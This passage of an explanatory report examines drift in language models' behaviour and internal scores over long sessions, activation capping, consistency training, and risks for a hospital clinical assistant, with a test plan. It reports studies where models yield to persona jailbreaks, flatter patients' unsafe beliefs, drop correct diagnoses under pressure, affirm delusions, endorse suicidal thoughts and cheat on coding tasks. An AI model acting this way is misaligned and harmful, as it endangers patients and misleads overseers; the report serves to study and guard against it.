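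With an axis of v = (0.6, 0.8) and a cap of 2.0, activations of (2, 0) have a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, which is 0.8 below the cap. The program adds 0.8 times v, or (0.48, 0.64), so the activations become (2.48, 0.64) and the projection becomes 2.0. Activations of (1.5, 2) have a projection of 2.5, which is already above the cap, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and the activations don't change.

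Lu and colleagues chose the cap using projections from 912,000 replies that the models had written as the default Assistant or as other characters. They tried caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful replies and preserving abilities. The 25th percentile is also close to the default Assistant's average projection, so the cap probably shifts many ordinary replies slightly. To get a useful effect, they had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

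In tests on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigns a persona likely to answer it, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Without a cap, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35% succeeding. Capping also mitigated Llama's drift in a simulated conversation with a user in distress, where the model had come to encourage suicidal thoughts.

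The cap did not reduce overall performance on four capability tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the results. However, Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the cap, so results on new tests may be somewhat worse.

A cap set on English text may not suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili. The default Assistant's average position was above the English cap in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and furthest below in those with little text on the web. The cap would therefore alter the model's activations in those 30 languages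 even without any drift. The researchers calculated this from the positions and did not test how capping would change the replies. A hospital that writes to patients in several languages would probably need to calibrate a cap for each.

Capping the Assistant Axis does not by itself correct drift in a success or preference score, because those scores measure activity along other directions. When the program adds 0.8 times v, a linear readout with weights w changes by 0.8 × ⟨w, v⟩. In the example, a readout with weights (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the axis, so its score stays at 1.6 after the correction, even if drift had lowered it from 3. A readout with weights (1, 0) overlaps with the axis, so its score rises from 2 to 2.48, whether or not it had drifted. Later layers might pass some of the correction on to other scores, but there is no reason to expect the amount to be exactly right.

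The directions that distinguish characters explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so a model can change a lot without moving along any of them. Even its tone may not follow the axis. *ContextEcho* reports a steering test in which moving Qwen3-32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis lowered its score for assistant-like tone by 0.24.

### Training before release

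Before anyone uses a model, its developer can try to make its good behaviour harder to dislodge. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with synthetic conversations from twelve fields, such as health and law, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

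The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. Training on some subjects also improved results on others. A model whose special data covered only health improved on 17 of 19 other tests, including one for cheating on impossible coding tasks, and a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on the ten representative tests they checked, so the reward seems to matter more than the conversations.

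In one study, "persistence" means how well good behaviour holds up under pressure. It was tested by putting a persona prompt before the conversation and averaging the scores on five health and mental health tests.

| Prompt | Comparison model | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

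The harmful persona lowered the comparison model's score by 0.251 points and the trained model's by 0.119. The helpful persona improved both scores by about 0.09, so the training had not simply made the model ignore prompts.

The trained model's alignment also declined less when Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for another model. But that other model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some or all of the same protection. One drawback of the special training was that refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

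All these tests are based on the model's replies. The researchers report no success or preference score, and Jagadeesh and colleagues list how models represent the traits internally as a question for future work. A single persona prompt also puts a different kind of pressure on a model than fifty routine requests do. The results make it plausible that training can stabilize expressed values, but they are weak evidence about internal scores in a long session.

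Another kind of training acts on activations directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) take a question and add an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. They then train the model so that its activations on the question resemble those it had without the cue:

loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

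The average covers all layers and all tokens in the ending that the two prompts share, and h₀ comes from the model before training. In the toy example from the first section, the letter's activations were (1, 2, 2) in a fresh session and (1, 2, 1) after fifty requests. The squared distance between them is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. If training reduced this distance to 0, the letter's score would return from 1 to 3.

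In a pilot experiment, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from a prompt without the cue into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the cue. The model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. In several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on activations reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about as well as training on the model's own answers to prompts without the cue. It was less effective against prompts designed to extract harmful replies.

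This method could stabilize every readout taken from the letter's tokens if a developer used long, unrelated sessions as the cue, whereas a cap corrects only one direction. But the method would have to match the activations closely, and the researchers used short cues, so it is untested for long sessions.

### Keeping justified change

A success score is useful only if it changes when the chance of success changes. Suppose an assistant has drafted a discharge letter, and a pharmacist points out that one dose is ten times too high. The score should fall, because the draft is now much less likely to be good enough to send. Applying the capping formula to Jiang and colleagues' value axis would keep the score high after the pharmacist's message, and the assistant might leave the dose uncorrected.

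A method for keeping a model stable should prevent changes caused by irrelevant text but allow those caused by good evidence. Consistency training can easily fail to separate the two. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four consistency training methods to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to ignore hints like "I believe the answer is B". On questions the models got wrong without a hint, the training reduced the influence of hints that named the right answer about as much as that of hints that named a different wrong answer.

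It is reasonable to ignore a hint like this even when it is right, because it contains no evidence. The result may not apply to a pharmacist's correction, which does contain evidence. But Gupta and colleagues also cite Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion.

The method can also preserve faults (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026). It trains the model to behave as it does without the cue, so a model that already behaves badly without the cue learns to do so more consistently.

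Researchers can adapt Gupta and colleagues' test for selectivity to value scores. Gupta and colleagues count a method as selective if it reduces the influence of wrong hints by at least 5 percentage points and that of right hints by at most half as much. For each anchor item, a researcher could write two messages of similar length and tone, only one of which gives a good reason to re-evaluate the item, and then score the item after each message, with and without the stabilizing method. The invented numbers below show how far the letter's success score falls.

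| Message before the letter is scored again | No method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An angry complaint about parking | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The pharmacist's correction of the dose | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Both methods remove 0.3 of the irrelevant fall. Method A passes because it removes only 0.1 of the justified fall, which is less than half of 0.3. Method B fails because it removes 0.7. In a study that used only complaints about parking, the two methods would look equally good.

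The messages should also come at several positions in the session. Gupta and colleagues trained with hints at the start of the prompt, and when wrong hints came at the end instead, two of their methods removed less than a tenth of the hints' influence. Including a false correction, in which the pharmacist objects to a correct dose, would also help. If the model can check the dose, its score should fall less than it does after a true correction.

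The fall of 1.0 without any stabilizing method may not be the right size, so for checkable tasks the researcher should compare it with the change in the model's success rate. Whether the score should fall or rise also depends on what it measures. A readout trained on final results, such as Xu and colleagues' value neurons, should perhaps rise after the pharmacist's message, because the model can now fix the letter.

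A preference score can't be compared with a count of successes, so the researcher has to decide in advance which messages are relevant. Some cases are debatable. For example, a complaint about a death on the ward is irrelevant to the rota, but it could be a good reason to handle a letter to the family differently.

OpenAI's persona experiment is similar to this test, although it measured replies and used instructions instead of evidence. The training reduced the effect of the harmful persona by 0.132 points but did not reduce the effect of the helpful persona, so it was selective by Gupta and colleagues' rule.

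Starting a fresh session would fail because it would remove the pharmacist's correction to the dose along with the complaint about parking. The hospital's software would have to carry the correction into the new session, for example by storing it in the patient's record, to keep the model from repeating the wrong dose.

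## What drift could mean for a clinical assistant

Suppose an assistant helps a hospital's doctors with forty consultations in one day. For each patient, it reads the record, suggests diagnoses, answers questions and drafts a letter. The hospital can leave one session open all day or start a fresh one for each patient. The table shows what could affect the fortieth patient.

| Route for drift | One open session | Fresh session for each patient |
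|---|---|---|
| Text about earlier patients | Yes | No |
| Earlier turns in the same consultation | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant's own notes in the patient's record | Yes | Yes |
| A summary made by compaction | Probably by the afternoon | Only in a very long consultation |
| Stored memory | If switched on | If switched on |
| A new system prompt or model version | Yes | Yes |

Fresh sessions remove the text about earlier patients, but stored memory can bring it back. If the assistant saves a note that many people with a cough had the same virus that morning, the next patient's session may start with that note. A mid-year model update affects every patient from the first consultation after the switch, rather than building up over a day like the other routes.

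### Carry-over from earlier patients

The few studies of carry-over between patients measured models' answers, not their value scores. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* (Boostani, Zouboulis and colleagues, 2026) tested the three chatbots on images of a common skin cancer and of conditions that resemble it. In a pilot, Gemini began to repeat the previous diagnosis after 10 to 12 similar cases, while ChatGPT and Claude did not.

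Earlier cases may be especially likely to influence a model's answers when the cases are similar. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* reports that, in manual tests, models sometimes answered from earlier prompts, particularly when the medical notes were alike. The main experiment used a separate session for each case. A clinic that sees twenty patients with coughs in a row may therefore have more reason to use fresh sessions than one with more varied cases.

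Earlier patients can also affect what an assistant looks up. *RAG in clinical practice* describes a cardiology assistant that searches treatment guidelines before it answers. In a fresh session, it correctly answered a question about drugs to prevent blood clots after bypass surgery. After ten earlier questions and answers, it misstated how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment, apparently because the earlier conversation had pulled its search towards less relevant passages. This is a single example, but it matters for monitoring because a success score could stay high when the model is confident about the wrong passage.

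### The assistant's own earlier judgement

A fresh session doesn't help if the patient's record contains the assistant's previous assessment. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied this using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At about three points in each stay, a model estimated the patient's chance of needing one within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment included.

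When Qwen3-8B had the previous assessment, the error of its later estimates rose in 46% of cases and fell in 30%, with an average increase of 3.6 percentage points. Seven other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters also did worse on average, by at least 0.4 points. But with or without the previous assessment, Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome barely better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5), so these accuracy figures may not apply to a more capable assistant.

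In a second experiment, which depends less on accuracy, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient data the same and changed only the earlier estimate shown to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points, or about 3 points for every 10. Taking an earlier estimate into account can be sensible because it may reflect information that is no longer available, but the researchers chose these estimates themselves, so they contained no such information.

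If 30% of an error carries over each time, an estimate that is 20 points too high in the morning makes the midday estimate 6 points too high and the evening estimate about 2 points too high. If every reassessment also pushed the estimate up by 5 points, the error would level off at about 7 points instead of fading. Zeng and Zhang found that estimates made with the previous assessment were 9.5 points higher on average than those made without it, which is some evidence of such a push.

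The model's risk estimate also changed more in response to evidence of worsening than to evidence of improvement. Strong evidence that breathing had worsened raised the estimate by 45 points, while matched evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of this gap arises because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained after the researchers allowed for this. The estimate might therefore stay too high for a patient who worsens and then recovers. Clinically neutral additions had no effect on the estimate, which is encouraging for stability, but they were short, and a morning of consultations would add much more text.

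### Changes within one consultation

Many models diagnose less accurately in conversation than from a complete record. On *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which allows up to 20 turns, the drop was 13 to 39 points. Missing information probably explains some of the drop. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate model in conversation, got 42% of diagnoses correct, although its questions covered only 14% of the items on the standard record.

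Some models do better in conversation and others do worse. On 333 tasks, *KlinikeBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 points when it could question the patient, while DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%. Both benchmarks test how well a model gathers evidence as well as whether its judgement is stable, so a lower score in conversation is weak evidence of drift.

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical exam questions with the answer options either all at once or one per turn. The information was the same in both formats. On questions based on the US licensing exam, 14 of the 17 models did worse when the options came one at a time, and average accuracy fell by 16.4 points. In another version, the correct option was missing and the models should have kept answering "none of the above",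 but the share of such answers fell by 32.4 points.

Part of this fall occurs because a model has another chance to switch at each turn. A model that has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong answer at each of three turns will keep the right one about 73% of the time (0.9³). The test also ended at the first wrong switch, so a model could not return to the right answer. In a real consultation it could, but the patient may act on the wrong answer first.

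Scores also fall on real patients' questions. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average grade dropped from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Follow-up questions can be harder than the first, so this doesn't show that the model would have answered the first question worse if asked it later.

### Patients and colleagues who push back

Pressure from a patient can affect a model much more than a neutral exchange does. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 five-turn dialogues in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, for example about taking two products that both contain paracetamol. The table shows how often 20 models agreed with these beliefs.

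| Patient's message | Replies that agreed |
|---|---|
| First question | 5.9% |
| Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

Most of the change came after one message. The dip at the third message suggests that the reply depends partly on the latest argument, as Lu and colleagues found for position on the Assistant Axis. However, 46% of replies at that point were noncommittal, so the models had mostly not returned to safe advice. Every dialogue presented the arguments in the same order, so the results can't separate the effect of the type of argument from that of the number of turns.

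Joy and Farhan's judge model counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the unsafe belief at all, even with warnings attached. By this measure, 21.9% of GPT-5.4-Mini's replies were unsafe, compared with 67.9% of Gemma-3-4B's. Instructing the models not to give in to the patient lowered the overall rate from 58% to about 44%.

In a hospital, pressure may also come from a senior colleague. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, took cases that a model had diagnosed correctly and challenged the diagnosis for three turns. GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its correct diagnoses when they only asked it to check its answer, and 96% when a simulated chief of medicine disagreed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and other models in the test were far steadier. Still, a hospital should include a colleague who objects without evidence in its own tests.

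### Distressed and delusional users

Lu and colleagues use conversations with distressed users to connect a change in activations to behaviour that could seriously harm a patient. In one, a simulated user grows attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama responds cautiously at first but later claims a special bond. When the user talks of leaving the world behind, Llama endorses the idea and misses the emergency. In another, a user tells Qwen3-32B about a trauma they are afraid to share. Qwen eventually presents itself as the user's constant companion, supports their withdrawal from other people and misses a possible allusion to suicide.

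Both models moved away from the Assistant end of the axis as these conversations went on. With activation capping, both models' replies encouraged contact with other people, and Llama's treated the suicidal thoughts as serious distress. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages to the capped models, so the later messages responded to the uncapped models' replies. A user might have written something quite different to a capped model.

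These were selected case studies, so they show that such a failure can happen but not how often. Nobody measured a success or preference score in these conversations.

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested versions of Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. In conversation, the models affirmed claims that they correctly criticized when shown them alone. When told at the fourth turn to be honest, a model objected, but it went back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the same line of conversation.

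Luthra suggested that the model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but did not test this. A test could replace the model's earlier agreeing replies with neutral ones and keep the user's messages the same. If the model then kept objecting, its own replies would be a likely cause. The study was small, and most of the interventions used a single model.

Both studies are limited by their use of simulated users. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations may not fully represent real ones, and they recommend a study with people. A simulated user can keep returning to a delusion because it was instructed to. A real patient might accept a correction, leave the chat or phone a relative, but might also persist for weeks. The studies can help a hospital identify failures to test for, but the hospital can't use them to estimate how many of its patients would experience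 one.

Longer conversations don't make every model less safe. 404 Media reports on a study in which the safer chatbots became more cautious as conversations with a seemingly delusional user went on. The newest GPT model and Claude did best, and Grok and Gemini did worst. A hospital therefore has to test the particular model it uses.

### From a changed score to a harmed patient

The studies above mostly concern models' answers. Drift in a value score could harm a patient only if several things happened in sequence. The table shows which steps have evidence from medical tests, which have evidence only from other fields, and which are conjecture.

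| Possible harm | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less self-correction | The success score rises without good reason | Shown only outside medicine |
| | A higher score reduces checking and explanation | Shown only outside medicine |
| | A wrong diagnosis reaches the patient as a result | Conjecture |
| Different balance of caution and choice | The framing of a case changes the values a model favours | Shown |
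| | Unrelated earlier text changes them | Shown only outside medicine |
| | The patient gets different advice as a result | Conjecture |
| Misleading alarm | A changed model or task shifts the rate of alarms | Shown only outside medicine |
| | Drift over a day of consultations does the same | Conjecture |
| | Staff overlook a patient in danger as a result | Conjecture |

**An inflated success score.** Suppose the thirty-first patient has chest pain, and the assistant first suggests a strained muscle, but a blood test in the record points to heart damage. A suitably low success score might lead the assistant to reconsider, but if the score is too high, the assistant may keep its first answer and explain it in a line or two, which also gives the doctor less to check.

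Tran found a success score that rose when Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer to a factual question, and Jiang and colleagues reduced backtracking in Qwen3-8B by steering it towards high value. The two studies used different readouts in different models, and neither involved a diagnosis. Nobody has shown that ordinary drift is large enough to reduce backtracking as steering did.

A long explanation would not prove that the assistant had checked its answer. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning variants of models were more accurate on medical questions, but that they could also use their reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion from a supposed expert. A success score that is too low could also do harm if it makes the assistant drop a correct diagnosis as soon as someone objects.

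**Drift could change how a clinical assistant balances caution against a patient's choice.** Some clinical decisions have no single right answer. For example, an older patient may want to go home even though they are likely to fall there. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) gave 50 such dilemmas to 12 models and 25 physicians and estimated how much weight each gave to four principles: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's interests), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

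Each option promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). For each principle v, Δ is the first option's number minus the second's, and w is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the principle. The chance p of choosing the first option follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = sum of w × Δ over the four principles

Suppose going home promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, while staying does the reverse. Then Δ is 2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the model recommends going home 65% of the time. If the two weights swap, the rate falls to 35%.

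In tests of real models, Chandak and colleagues asked each one about each case ten times, and the median model gave at least nine identical answers in 82% of cases. The physicians disagreed with one another far more, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had more than 70% support. A small drift in a model's priorities might therefore leave most of its recommendations unchanged but reverse a few, each for nearly every patient in the situation it covers, whereas forty doctors with different priorities would not all change in the same direction at once.

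The wording of a case can affect which values a model favours. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models more often chose steps that favoured autonomy or beneficence when the case named an individual or a medical team as the decision-maker instead of a committee. This change may be appropriate, because committees have different duties from bedside doctors. It would be a problem if drafting committee papers made a model less likely to choose those steps in a later consultation, but nobody appears to have tested that.

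Suppose the hospital asks a doctor to review any consultation whose success score falls below a threshold, set so that 5% of consultations trigger an alarm, or two of the forty. If the scores follow a bell curve and drift down by half a standard deviation, about 13% fall below the threshold, which triggers five alarms. In an open session, most of the extra alarms would come in the afternoon, and staff might start to ignore them.

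An upward drift is harder to notice. If the scores rise by half a standard deviation, the forty consultations produce fewer than one alarm on average. Suppose that before the drift, the scores of dangerous consultations were centred on the threshold, with the same spread. The alarm would catch 50% of them before the drift and 31% after it. A day with few alarms could therefore mean that the readout has drifted, so the hospital should also review some consultations at random.

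### Legal duties after release

Whether medical-device law applies depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. Software intended to diagnose patients is usually a medical device, but software that only draws up staff rotas is not. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some software that supports health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

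US manufacturers of regulated devices must handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report within ten working days any death or serious injury that a device may have caused. These duties begin with an incident or complaint, so a slow drift that nobody connects with an injury might never lead to a report.

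A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new FDA review. The manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes that follow the plan need no separate review. For an assistant built on a rented language model, the plan could specify the tests that each new version must pass.

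The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) puts more emphasis on continuous monitoring. Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs certification by an independent body, and a significant change may need that body's approval.

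The EU's AI Act (2024) treats AI in such medical devices as high-risk. It requires providers to monitor their systems after release and to have them reassessed after a substantial modification that the first assessment did not cover. Hospitals must monitor the system according to its instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

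None of these laws requires anyone to measure a model's value scores or to test the model after forty consultations, and they can't help a hospital that doesn't know its model has changed. A hospital that rents an assistant should ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed model version, notice before any update, and enough time to compare the old and new versions.

### A test plan with reference cases

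The hospital can use invented patients as anchor items. A workable set has 60 reference cases: 30 diagnoses with an agreed answer, 20 dilemmas and 10 messages from patients in distress. Two clinicians should review each case independently. Chandak and colleagues' reviewers rejected 60 of 110 candidates, so the hospital should expect to write more than twice as many cases as it needs.

As a baseline, the hospital runs each case 20 times in a fresh session, for 1,200 runs in total. This shows how much the answers vary without drift.

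**Open session.** Staff script ten clinic days with the consultations in different orders. They test every case after 10, 20 and 40 consultations, twice at each position, each time in a separate copy of the session that they then discard. That gives 60 cases × 10 days × 3 positions × 2 repeats = 3,600 runs, again 20 for each case at each position. Some days should include many similar patients, because carry-over may be more likely on those days.

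A fresh session doesn't remove what is already in the record, so this test varies the record. Staff add an earlier assessment by the assistant, correct in one run and clearly wrong in another. They also add an unsupported objection from a senior doctor in some runs and a valid correction, such as a new blood result, in others. The assistant should change its answer in response to the blood result but not the objection.

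Clinicians set the tolerances before they see any results. The numbers in the table are only examples.

| Measure | Example of a tolerance | Action if exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | Fall of at most 5 points | Shorten sessions or keep the old version |
| Recommendation in a dilemma | Shift of at most 30 points in any case | Clinicians review the case |
| Unsafe reply to a patient in distress | None in 200 runs | Stop use with patients |
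| Average success or preference score | Shift of at most half the spread between cases | Check the readout and the answers |

The number of runs limits how strict these tolerances can be. With 600 runs in each condition and an accuracy of about 80%, chance can produce a difference of up to about 4.5 points, so a tolerance of 2 points would cause many false alarms. For a single dilemma with 20 runs and evenly split answers, chance can produce a shift of about 30 points. Zero unsafe replies in 200 runs suggests a true rate below about 1.5% (3 divided by 200). A hospital that wants evidence of a rate below 0.5% needs 600 runs without a failure. All these figures assume the runs are independent.

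Drift in the internal value score has the mildest consequence in the table because nobody knows how much drift is harmful. A hospital using a closed model, whose activations it can't read, can leave out that row and run the rest of the plan on the model's text output. If the hospital can read activations, it should compare the scores with the model's answers over several months before using the scores to trigger alarms.

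The hospital should repeat the baseline every month and run the whole test before any change to the model version, the system prompt, the stored memory or the guideline search. The pattern of failures helps staff find the cause. If the cases pass in fresh sessions but fail after 40 consultations, the length of the session is the likely cause. If they also fail in fresh sessions, something about the model or the software around it has probably changed. If they pass in both but alarms in the live service increase, staff should check whether the clinic is seeing different patients.
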